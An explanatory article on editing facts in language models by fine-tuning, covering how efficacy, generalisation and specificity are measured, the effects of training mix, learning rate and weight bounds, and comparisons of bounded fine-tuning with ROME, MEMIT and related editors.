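# Efficacy and specificity in knowledge editing by fine-tuning: the effects of training mix, learning rate and number of steps

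## What fine-tuning an edit involves and how its effects are measured

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in an existing language model's answers without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its facts are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. The weights stop changing when training stops, so a model trained in 2022 still names officeholders who have since left. The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, training the model a little further on a small set of new examples.

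The same training also changes the model's other answers. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) defined the task as changing a few chosen facts while leaving every other fact as it was. They used plain fine-tuning to train the first layer of BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, on 32 changed facts. The model then gave the new answer to 77.5 per cent of questions about those facts, but its accuracy on the facts that were meant to stay the same fell from about 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Researchers call this kind of loss forgetting.

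The training mix (the proportion of edit-related to other data), the learning rate and the number of steps all affect how much a model forgets. Researchers disagree about which matters most, and some of that disagreement is about measurement, so this section first describes what happens in a training run and what the tests measure.

### From a sentence to a changed model

In January 2023 Wes Moore succeeded Larry Hogan as governor of Maryland. A model whose training text ends in 2022 might complete "The governor of Maryland is" with "Larry Hogan". The edit is the change from Hogan to Moore. An update example is any training text that states or uses the new fact, and the simplest is the sentence "The governor of Maryland is Wes Moore."

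The loss measures how wrong the model still is during training. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired text. If the model gives "Wes Moore" a probability of 0.1% after the prompt, the loss is 6.9. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.01. Naive fine-tuning computes the loss over the whole sentence, so it also trains the model to produce the words "The governor of Maryland is". Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, compute the loss only on the answer, given the prompt, hoping for a more focused change that does less damage elsewhere.

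The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Moving every weight a short way against its slope lowers the loss. One such move is a step, and the learning rate, usually written η, scales its length:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Many runs use an optimiser called Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size before multiplying by η. The same learning rate, such as 0.001, can therefore change the weights by different amounts under Adam and under the plain rule above.

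Trainers usually average the gradient for each step over a batch of examples, and they call one pass through the whole training set an epoch. The number of steps is the number of epochs times the number of examples, divided by the batch size. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, up to 3,000 facts that it had previously failed to produce. They used ten epochs, batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001. For 3,000 examples, that comes to 188 steps per epoch and nearly 1,900 in all. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used a far shorter run to fine-tune one layer of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, as a baseline for their own method. They trained for at most 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, and stopped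 earlier if the loss reached 0.01.

Changing all eight billion weights of a model takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. Where the model has a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, which is what Pletenev and colleagues used, B and A together hold 8,192. LoRA restricts the kind of change that training can make to a matrix. It sets no limit on the size of the change.

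If the edit succeeds, the model completes the prompt with "Wes Moore" after the last step. But no part of the network stores only the name of Maryland's governor. According to Zhu and colleagues, a fact is spread across many weights, and each weight can affect many facts. The weights that fine-tuning changed also help produce the model's answer about the governor of Texas, and possibly its French grammar.

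### What to ask the edited model

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer when asked for it directly. Some papers call this reliability or edit success. For the Maryland edit, the test prompt is the same as the training prompt, "The governor of Maryland is", and the right answer is Wes Moore.

Generalisation is how often the model gives the new answer when the question is reworded. For example, it should also answer "Wes Moore" when asked "Who is in charge of Maryland's state government?" A model can pass the first test and fail this one if training has only taught it to associate one string of words with another.

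Specificity, which many papers call locality, is how far behaviour unrelated to the edit stays the same. For example, the prompt "The governor of Texas is" should still produce "Greg Abbott". Typically, an edit fails on specificity when the new answer also appears for other subjects. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, which would fail if the model also named baseball as the sport of Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. Pletenev and colleagues report an extreme case in which, after training on just ten new facts, the model answered "Alençon", a town in Normandy, in 9,393 cases.

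Papers don't always use the same names for these measures. Zhu and colleagues train on "What is the continent that Della Pia Glacier is located?" and test on "What continent is Della Pia Glacier found on?" Their accuracy on modified facts therefore measures generalisation, although they report it where other papers report efficacy. An edit can also score well on efficacy and generalisation before anyone has measured its specificity. After the United States elections of November 2022, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to include the new members of Congress, senators and governors. They used MEMIT, their own editor, which calculates a weight change by formula instead of fine-tuning. They reported 100 per cent efficacy and 94 per cent generalisation, but neither figure measures how the edits affected the model's answers about politicians who stayed in office.

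### COUNTERFACT and ZsRE

Two datasets supply most of the test questions. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced COUNTERFACT in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, along with ROME, an editor that handles one fact at a time. COUNTERFACT holds 21,919 false statements, each contradicting a true one. They chose false statements because a model may already lean towards a true one, which would make an edit look easier than it is. In one record, Percy Snow, an American football linebacker, is a goaltender. Two rewordings test generalisation, and they can begin with a sentence on another subject, so the model has to pick out the question from unrelated text.

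The specificity test consists of ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay true. For Percy Snow, these subjects are other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr. and Mike Curtis. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, a database query finds other things in Paris, such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. The test uses similar subjects on the reasoning that they have similar representations inside the network, so an edit to one is most likely to affect the others. The Maryland edit has no such neighbours because Larry Hogan was not governor of any other state, so a tester would have to use other states with other governors.

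COUNTERFACT scores every question by comparing the probabilities of two answers. An edit counts as effective if "goaltender" has a higher probability than "linebacker" after the prompt about Percy Snow. A neighbourhood prompt counts as intact if "linebacker" still has the higher probability for Clay Matthews Jr. The model doesn't have to write either word to pass, and a model that has begun to produce nonsense can still rank the two correctly.

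ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a set of questions with answers, for example "The artwork Gideon's Way was by who?" with the answer John Creasey. In the version most editing papers use, each record has the question, a rewording and one unrelated question drawn at random from the dataset. Scoring is stricter than in COUNTERFACT, since the model's most probable answer must be the right one. (Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark from another version of the same dataset, with false answers put in, and measured accuracy on all the facts that they had left alone.)

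Testing a model on random questions is a poor way to detect damage from an edit. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), and its accuracy on ZsRE's unrelated questions fell from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent. On COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood prompts, fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 78.1 to 40.4. GPT-J scored 10.3 on the neighbourhood prompts after fine-tuning, with an efficacy of 100.

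ZsRE's specificity figure has a second weakness, which is that it measures accuracy on unrelated questions rather than whether the answers change. Unedited GPT-J gets 27.0 per cent of these questions right. After the fine-tuning by Gangadhar and Stratos, which included other facts in the same format, it got 35.6 per cent right. On a strict reading of specificity, even these extra correct answers are side effects. They could also hide losses, since a model that corrects ten wrong answers and spoils five right ones shows a net improvement. Specificity tests also differ in their prompts. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), for example, places the edited sentence in front of each neighbourhood prompt.

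Neither dataset tests whether the model can still do arithmetic or follow an argument, so researchers also measure general capability with broad tests. Pletenev and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice examination of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, a set of trick questions that some people also get wrong. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, averaged MMLU with two further sets of questions on common sense and science. Reading the model's output can reveal another kind of damage. Meng and colleagues score fluency by how varied the word sequences in generated text are. In the MEMIT paper, their fine-tuned GPT-J had an efficacy of 99.4 per cent after 10,000 edits, but its fluency score fell from 622 to 294, which they describe as complete generation failure.

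### Two summary scores

Papers often rank methods by a single number, commonly calculated in one of two ways. Zhu and colleagues use the plain average of accuracy on the modified facts and accuracy on the unmodified ones. This average is easy to read, but high accuracy on one set of facts can offset low accuracy on the other. Their BERT model with 77.5 per cent accuracy on the modified facts and 0.4 per cent on the unmodified ones averages 39 per cent, the same as a model with 39 per cent on both.

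Papers that use COUNTERFACT or ZsRE mostly report the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity: three divided by the sum of the three reciprocals. Unedited GPT-J shows how it behaves. On COUNTERFACT, Meng and colleagues report 15.2 for efficacy (in that share of cases the model already gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one), 17.7 for generalisation and 83.5 for specificity. Then

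3 ÷ (1/15.2 + 1/17.7 + 1/83.5) = 3 ÷ (0.0658 + 0.0565 + 0.0120) = 3 ÷ 0.1343 ≈ 22.3

The published score is 22.4, and the small difference is consistent with rounding in the three inputs. The plain average of the same figures is 38.8. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its inputs, so high specificity cannot make up for a failed edit.

The table gives both scores for GPT-J on COUNTERFACT. The second row comes from the ROME paper, where each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model. The other rows come from the MEMIT paper.

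| GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 38.8 | 22.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning, one edit at a time | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 69.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay, 10,000 edits | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 87.1 | 85.8 |

A model that has learnt nothing and a model that gets nine neighbours in ten wrong have similar harmonic means, 22.4 and 25.5, so a reader cannot tell them apart by this score alone.

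A score of 100 also means different things on the two datasets. On ZsRE, an editor with perfect efficacy and generalisation that left GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated prompts unchanged at 27.0 would have a harmonic mean of only 52.6. MEMIT comes close to this, with 50.8. Gangadhar and Stratos reach 62.0, which was possible only because accuracy on unrelated prompts increased.

### Why an edit disturbs other answers: a simplified model

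A small calculation shows where the damage comes from. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any real network.

Let the edit loss be the loss on the Maryland sentence, and let the unrelated loss be the average loss on facts that should stay put. Suppose earlier training has brought the unrelated loss close to a minimum, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. The ground there is flat, so a very short move in any direction costs almost nothing. A longer move costs more, and how much more depends on how sharply the valley curves. Write g for the gradient of the edit loss and H for the curvature of the unrelated loss, a matrix of second derivatives. A step of size η along the edit gradient (downhill, against g) then has two effects:

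- it lowers the edit loss by about η|g|²;
- it raises the unrelated loss by about ½η²gᵀHg.

The gain is proportional to the learning rate η, and the damage is proportional to η². If |g|² = 1 and gᵀHg = 20, a step with η = 0.1 gives a gain of 0.1 and damage of 0.1, while a step with η = 0.05 gives a gain of 0.05 and damage of 0.025. Halving the learning rate halves the gain and cuts the damage by three quarters, so the smaller step does half as much damage per unit of gain.

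After one step of 0.05, the edit is only half learnt, and a second step of 0.05 in the same direction brings both totals back to 0.1. The second step does three times the damage of the first, 0.075 against 0.025, because it no longer starts from the bottom of the valley. In this model, the damage depends on how far the weights have moved in total, so two short steps do as much as one long one. Lowering the learning rate at a fixed number of steps may therefore only mean less training. An experiment that does this and finds less forgetting has not shown that the rate itself made the difference. To show that, it would have to train both models until they had learnt the edit equally well.

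Marek and colleagues made such a comparison by training small models on English, then fine-tuning them on Spanish at different learning rates until all reached the same loss on Spanish. Models fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English, with diminishing returns. At the lowest rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, and lowering the rate did not reduce forgetting further. The illustration fits the results at these low rates but leaves something out at higher ones, probably that the slope changes during a long step, so the step overshoots where several shorter ones would have changed direction.

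The formula for the damage predates its use on language models. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) derives it for networks that learn one task after another. If Δw is the total change in the weights during the second task and H is the Hessian of the first task's loss, forgetting of the first task is about ½ΔwᵀHΔw, which is at most half the greatest curvature times the squared length of Δw. On this account, the learning rate affects forgetting through the length of Δw, since larger steps move the weights further from the old solution. Zhu and colleagues reached the same expression for edits, and *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies it to sequential safety and capability training.

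This analysis rests on assumptions that can fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights change enough, but cite evidence that large networks behave smoothly near their minima. They also assume that the direction of Δw is random relative to the directions in which the old task's loss rises steeply. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction usually has little overlap with those steep directions, so the damage should usually be well below the upper limit. The assumption of randomness is doubtful for an edit, because the Maryland and Texas sentences use much the same weights. If the reasoning behind COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood prompts is right, the edit gradient points directly towards changes that easily disturb the model's predictions about other governors.

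The assumption that the model starts at a minimum of the loss on unrelated questions may also be wrong. GPT-J answers 27 per cent of ZsRE's unrelated questions correctly, so it can hardly be at a minimum for them. Away from a minimum, the loss slopes, so training can make unrelated answers better or worse. Zhu and colleagues come closer to meeting the assumption by fine-tuning BERT on the original facts before editing it.

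### Unrelated examples, added or substituted

The obvious way to protect other facts is to include some of them in the training data. Unrelated examples are training examples that have the same format as the update examples but state other facts, such as "The governor of Texas is Greg Abbott". General text, such as ordinary web pages or pretraining data, can protect the model's wider abilities in the same way.

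The valley picture predicts that unrelated examples do little at first. The average gradient of the unrelated loss is zero at the bottom of the valley, so adding it to the edit gradient doesn't change the first step. It has an effect only once the weights have moved and some damage is done. With the numbers above, the unrelated loss rises with a slope of 20 times the distance travelled, while the edit loss falls with a slope of 1. If both losses are weighted equally, the slopes balance at a distance of 0.05, where the edit loss has fallen by 0.05 and the unrelated loss has risen by 0.025. From there training can make progress only along directions in which the unrelated loss is less curved, and unrelated examples are useful because they steer it into those directions.

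De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, saw this sequence in image classifiers that learned new categories while rehearsing stored examples of old ones. They tested the networks after every training step, whereas most earlier work tested them only after a task was finished. Accuracy on the old task collapsed within the first steps and then partly recovered. The gradient from the rehearsed examples was near zero at the start and grew only as the network forgot the old task, so some of the old knowledge present at the end had been relearnt. In one test with rotated handwritten digits, raising the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points and the lowest accuracy during training from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports the dip even when training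 replays all of the old data, so storing more old examples would not have removed it.

These networks are small image classifiers, so the depth of the dip can't be assumed to carry over to a language model. The order of events may still matter, because runs that stop after 25 steps, or as soon as the edit loss is low enough, could end during the dip, before training on the unrelated examples has had time to repair any of the damage.

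Unrelated examples can be brought in in two ways, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. The first is to add them and keep every update example. Gangadhar and Stratos did this with 10,000 edits. For each edit they trained on the statement itself, 15 variants with random words in front, and 20 unrelated facts, for a total of 360,000 examples. More than half of these are unrelated facts, but the model still trains on all 160,000 update examples in every epoch, so its exposure to the edits does not fall if the number of epochs stays the same. The second is to keep the total fixed and replace some update examples with unrelated facts. This reduces exposure to the edits, since a total of 160,000 examples in the same proportions would include only about 71,000 update examples.

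How changed and unchanged facts are mixed in training can determine whether an edit works at all. Zhu and colleagues added 128 unrelated examples to each batch of 128 update examples, so the number of update examples per step stayed the same. They also tried drawing batches at random from all the facts, changed and unchanged. Changed facts were rare in that pool, so each batch contained few of them, and accuracy on them ended at only about 50 per cent. If that run showed little forgetting, the most likely reason would be that the model had learned little from the edits.

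When a trainer fixes the number of steps instead of the number of epochs, examples added to the training mix take the place of some repetitions of the update examples, which is easy to miss. Doubling the number of examples, with the same batch size and number of steps, halves how often each update example appears.

Adding known facts to the training mix can slow the learning of new ones, even when the model sees each new fact just as often. Pletenev and colleagues kept training at ten epochs and varied the number of known facts added for each new one. With 3,000 new facts, the model learned 98 per cent of them when no known facts were added, 92 per cent with one known fact per new fact, and 48 per cent with ten. With 500 new facts, the drop was slight, from 100 to 97 per cent. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to slower convergence rather than to any limit on what the model can learn.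 If they are right, more epochs would close the gap but also move the weights further.

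## Limiting how far the weights may move

If fine-tuning on new facts damages old ones by default, and adding old facts to the training data doesn't prevent it, then the remedy has to act directly on the weights. Zhu and colleagues first set out this view in full in December 2020. Their models are small and old by present standards, and later papers mostly use their method as a baseline to beat, but the reasoning behind it is still in use.

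### The bound and how training enforces it

Ideally, training would lower the loss on the edits while keeping the loss on all other facts almost where it was. Zhu and colleagues write this as a constrained problem:

minimise the average loss on the update examples,
subject to: average rise in loss on the unrelated examples ≤ δ

Enforcing this is expensive, because it means running the model over all the unrelated examples again and again, and their main dataset has nearly 1.3 million training sentences. They therefore replace the limit on loss with a limit on distance:

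minimise the average loss on the update examples,
subject to: ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ is the weights before the edit and θ the weights after it. The substitution relies on the loss being continuous, so if the weights change little, the loss on other facts should also change little. Zhu and colleagues tried two measures of distance, the straight-line distance and the largest change in any single weight (the ℓ∞ norm). The ℓ∞ norm gave more stable results.

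The bound is easy to enforce under the ℓ∞ norm. After each Adam step, the trainer moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. With δ = 0.004, a weight that started at 0.300 has to stay between 0.296 and 0.304, so if a step takes it to 0.307, the trainer resets it to 0.304. This method is called projected gradient descent because each reset replaces the weights with the nearest permitted ones.

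The bound limits each weight separately, so the total distance they can move depends on how many are trainable. If n weights all move by δ, the total distance is δ√n. One layer of BERT-Base has about seven million weights and the whole model has 110 million, so the same δ lets the weights move about four times as far when every layer is trainable as when only one is. In the valley picture, damage grows with the square of the distance, so this could do up to sixteen times the damage for the same curvature. A δ that works for one model or layer is therefore a poor guide to the right δ for another.

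### What the bound achieved on BERT

The main experiments used T-REx, a set of 34,039 facts with supporting sentences from Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues trained the model on sentences with the answer masked out, such as one about a dancer from [MASK], and tested it on the same facts in a fixed template ("Natalie Lowe was born in [MASK]"). The pretrained BERT-Base answered 28.85 per cent of these test questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after they trained its first layer on 32 changed facts.

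| Bound δ | Changed facts (%) | Other facts (%) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6 | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.002 | 58.1 | 23.5 | 40.8 |
| 0.004 | 71.3 | 17.7 | 44.5 |
| No bound | 75.0 | 0.3 | 37.7 |

If δ, the bound on how far the weights may move, is very small, the model keeps its old answers and learns few of the new ones, while a very large δ amounts to plain fine-tuning. Training the middle or last layer without a bound was no better, leaving accuracy on the other facts at 0.8 and 0.5 per cent respectively.

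Zhu and colleagues chose the δ with the highest unweighted average of accuracy on the edited facts and accuracy on the rest, which in this table is 0.004. This average counts a percentage point on the 32 edited facts as much as a point on the other 34,007. Raising δ from 0.002 to 0.004 gained about four more edits but lost about 2,000 correct answers on other facts. Anyone who cared mainly about specificity would have chosen a smaller δ.

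Their best BERT result came from first fine-tuning BERT-Base on the original facts, which raised its accuracy to 50.5 per cent, and then training only the last layer on the 32 changed facts under a bound. The model got 77.84 per cent on the changed facts and 43.40 per cent on the others. Without the bound, training the same layer had given 82.5 per cent on the changed facts and 1.1 per cent on the others. The bound therefore lowered accuracy on the edits by about five points and raised it on the other facts by 42 points. Accuracy on the other facts was still seven points lower than before the edits, a net loss of some 2,400 facts for 32 edits.

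This result also depended on the old facts, because Zhu and colleagues trained the model on them immediately before the editing run, though not during it. Nobody can fully repeat that preparation for a large language model whose pretraining data is undisclosed.

Bounded training also worked better on a single layer than on the whole network. Training the last layer worked best for a few edits, and training the first worked best as the number grew. ALBERT, a related model, cannot be trained one layer at a time because its layers all share one set of weights. When its accuracy on the changed facts was 75.4 per cent, its accuracy on the others fell from 48.0 to 25.6 per cent. As the number of edits increased, accuracy fell for every single-layer setting, and more steeply on the unchanged facts. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the small capacity of one layer.

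### Why half-and-half batches helped so little

The most obvious objection is that the model forgets the unchanged facts because they are missing from the training data. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training on batches with equal numbers of update examples and unrelated examples, while keeping the limit on how far the weights could move. Each cell below gives accuracy on the changed facts, then on the unchanged facts.

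| Edits and starting model | Layer trained | Update examples only (%) | Half-and-half batches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, pretrained | First | 71.3 / 17.7 | 70.0 / 17.5 |
| 32, first tuned on the facts | Last | 77.8 / 43.4 | 74.3 / 46.5 |
| 512, first tuned on the facts | First | 72.9 / 21.1 | 73.3 / 18.5 |
| 512, first tuned on the facts | Middle | 71.1 / 16.2 | 76.0 / 8.7 |
| 512, first tuned on the facts | Last | 69.9 / 14.7 | 70.6 / 15.3 |

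For 32 edits to the tuned model, the unrelated examples raised the score on the old facts by three points but lowered the score on the new ones by three and a half. For 512 edits, they worsened the results in two of the three layers. Half-and-half batches lowered the plain average in four of the five rows and raised it by less than one point in the fifth.

The explanation is how often the model saw each fact in Zhu and colleagues' run with 512 edits. One pass through the update examples took 112 steps of 128 sentences each, or about 14,300 sentences, which is 28 for each changed fact. Over ten epochs, the model saw each changed fact about 280 times. In the same 1,120 steps, it saw about 143,000 unrelated sentences, roughly a tenth of those available. That is about four sentences for each of the roughly 33,500 unchanged facts.

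A batch split evenly between old and new facts gives the two groups equal total weight. But there are 65 times as many old facts, so each old fact has about one sixty-fifth of the influence of a new one. Zhu and colleagues describe the bias as tenfold because training repeats the edits for ten epochs, but the bias per fact is considerably larger.

Sampling in natural proportion removes this bias, but also the emphasis on the edits. It gave about 50 per cent accuracy on the changed facts, the same as the tuned model's accuracy on all facts before any change. The model had learned the edits about as well as its other facts, and BERT gets about half of those right when the test rewords them. Zhu and colleagues expect retraining on a fully corrected training set to reach the same limit.

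A model that scores 75 per cent on the edits is therefore much more accurate on them than on the old facts on average. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when the edits need such high accuracy, some forgetting "might be inevitable" even with the old facts available, at least under a uniform limit on weight changes. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that old facts don't help.

The experiments also leave a large gap between the two mixtures, since unrelated data made up half of every batch in one and nearly all of it in the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger unrelated share could reduce the bias, but they see no guarantee that the edits would still succeed and report no run with such a share. They mention only preliminary experiments with mixed batches and no bound on weight changes, in which forgetting persisted, and give no figures. Their case against relying on the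 training mix is therefore fairly weak, and Gangadhar and Stratos, among others, later got much better results from mixed data.

### From proposed method to weak baseline

Other researchers soon used bounded fine-tuning as a point of comparison. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) compared its own editor with plain fine-tuning and with Zhu and colleagues' version. The figures that later papers copied, however, come from Meng and colleagues' ROME paper, which calls plain fine-tuning FT and the bounded kind FT+L (others write FT-L). For GPT-2 XL on COUNTERFACT, with one edit at a time, they are:

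| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The bound recovers 30 points of specificity but lowers generalisation by 39 points, and the harmonic mean hardly changes. In one example, the edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The FT-L model wrote that Curie worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, which fits the edit. Given a different opening, it reverted to writing about the discovery of radium.

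ROME treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table. It finds the vector that represents the subject, uses gradient descent to find an output vector that produces the new answer, and writes the pair into the matrix by formula, disturbing other entries as little as possible. MEMIT does the same for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Meng and colleagues say they spread it because Zhu and colleagues observed that smaller weight changes are safer. MEMIT therefore shares the idea behind the bound, though it outperforms fine-tuning with the bound.

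Fifteen volunteers also compared text from ROME and FT-L models after 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to find the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but rated it somewhat less fluent.

Meng and colleagues tuned both baselines modestly. They trained one layer at a learning rate of 0.0005 and stopped once the loss reached 0.03. To choose settings, they ran at most 25 steps on 50 facts, varying the layer for both baselines and also trying three values of the bound for FT-L. They chose a bound of 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J.

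These bounds are very tight for that learning rate. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In GPT-2 XL, one step therefore takes most weights to the edge of their range. In GPT-J, the first step overshoots the range tenfold and the trainer cuts it back. After that, training mostly determines which end of its range each weight occupies. The bound controls how far the model moves, and the learning rate hardly matters as long as it stays this large. Some researchers have since argued that both baselines were badly trained.

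FT-L also differs from the original method in its training text. Zhu and colleagues trained on many sentences for each fact, about 28 on average in the 512-edit run, and their generalisation score of 77.84 per cent is good for a bounded run. In the ROME paper, FT and FT-L train on a single prompt, while ROME computes its change from versions of the prompt with random text in front. FT generalised much better than FT-L from the same single prompt, so the bound clearly mattered. But some of FT-L's weakness probably comes from the lack of variety in its training text. The models and scoring rules are too different to say how much.

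The meanings of "FT" and "FT-L" have also shifted between papers, so a reader who sees that a new editor beats one of them needs to check what that baseline did. The baseline that *MQuAKE* (2023) calls FT is bounded, with the same coefficient of 0.00005 for GPT-J and the larger Vicuna-7B. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) credits Zhu and colleagues for its FT baseline on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), the method labelled FT-L trains a single layer with no bound.

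### Bounded fine-tuning on a diffusion model

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares bounded fine-tuning with two versions of MEMIT on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion weights. Such a model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to LLaDA and also made a corrected version for answers of more than one token (a word or part of a word). They tested all three methods on the same edits, 500 from COUNTERFACT and 200 with two-token answers from KAMEL, a set of facts with longer answers.

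| LLaDA | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTERFACT, bounded fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| COUNTERFACT, adapted MEMIT | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| COUNTERFACT, corrected MEMIT | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| KAMEL, bounded fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| KAMEL, adapted MEMIT | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| KAMEL, corrected MEMIT | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

As with GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning on COUNTERFACT learns nearly every edit in its original wording but fails on most rewordings. General capability hardly changed, with an average score on six tests of 76.3 before the edits and 76.2 after.

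The specificity figures are low because Park and Jo count a neighbouring fact as intact only if the model writes the right answer, and unedited LLaDA does so for just 17.7 per cent of COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood prompts. All three edited models score slightly above that, so the test has little room to detect damage. Their scores are close enough that specificity is reasonably well matched on COUNTERFACT. It is less well matched on KAMEL, where fine-tuning scores 0.18 and MEMIT 0.12. A looser bound might have improved fine-tuning's generalisation somewhat on KAMEL while lowering its specificity towards MEMIT's.

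Park and Jo tried to make the baseline fair by varying the strength of the bound and reporting the best-performing setting. They don't describe a search over the learning rate, the number of steps or the layer, and they don't say how they decided which setting was best. They also don't mention training on reworded prompts, whereas MEMIT again optimises over prompts with random text in front. The result is good evidence that bounded fine-tuning, as editing papers usually run it, generalises worse than targeted editing, but it doesn't separate the effect of the bound from the effect of the training text.

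### Limiting damage instead of distance

The distance the weights move is only an indirect measure of damage to the model. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023), a survey, objects that even a minor change to a deep network's weights can alter many of its predictions. A uniform bound also blocks large changes in directions that would do no harm. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that penalising distance from the original weights improved MEMIT's results on both edits and later general tests, but made another formula-based editor, EMMET, worse at editing with no appreciable benefit elsewhere.

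In 2020, Zhu and colleagues had already tried limiting ½ΔwᵀHΔw instead, using an approximation to the curvature H. This did no better than the ℓ∞ bound, and they did not pursue it further.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, returned to the original objective of lowering the edit loss while keeping the loss on a reference set nearly unchanged. They estimate the curvature of the reference loss once, from samples of Wikipedia text. At every step, they remove the part of the edit gradient that lies along the most sharply curved directions. The weights can therefore move far, but only in directions that barely change the reference loss. The method still needs general text, but uses it to measure curvature rather than to train the model, and as few as 100 samples were enough.

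Ikram and colleagues also avoid assuming that the model starts at a minimum of the loss. They replace the change in loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the change predicted by the slope at the starting point. For the standard language-model loss, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new predictions differ from the old ones. It is close to the strict reading of specificity, since it counts corrections as changes too.

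With 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the projected method reached 80.5 per cent efficacy and 69.0 per cent generalisation, with another language model judging the written answers. Plain fine-tuning reached 46.8 and 43.1 per cent. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored 73.5 before editing, 76.0 after the projected method and 50.0 after plain fine-tuning. Protecting general capability therefore did not make the edits less effective in this experiment. Ikram and colleagues suggest that it even helps, because a damaged model is less able to write out an answer it has learnt.

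Fine-tuning can gain some of that advantage without estimating curvature. In the same comparison, fine-tuning only one carefully chosen layer reached 69.5 per cent efficacy and 59.7 per cent generalisation, with a GSM8K score of 75.5. Its performance dropped sharply at 10,000 edits, while that of the projected method did not. Ikram and colleagues attribute the drop to a single layer having too little capacity for so many changes, the same explanation Zhu and colleagues gave for BERT.

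## Adding unrelated facts to the training data

A model may forget old facts because of what it is trained on, rather than how far its weights move. Plain fine-tuning computes its loss only on the new facts, so the loss doesn't penalize changes to old answers. If this is the main cause, the remedy is to add examples of what should stay the same, without limiting how far the weights move or otherwise changing fine-tuning.

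Gangadhar and Stratos make the best case for this view. They put no limit on the weight changes and used LoRA only to save computation. With 10,000 COUNTERFACT edits to GPT-J, their method reached a harmonic mean of 86.5, compared with 85.8 for MEMIT.

### The training set

One of Gangadhar and Stratos's edits makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, and the loss covers only the word "English". Each edit has 15 variants, which add random words written by the unedited model, such as "The present invention relates," in front of the prompt. Gangadhar and Stratos call these variants paraphrases, though the prompt itself keeps its wording.

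The 20 unrelated facts for each edit were drawn at random from the dataset's training split, excluding any fact used in the evaluation. Every example had the same weight in the loss, so the unrelated facts made up 56 per cent of the total weight. Training took two to two and a half hours on eight GPUs.
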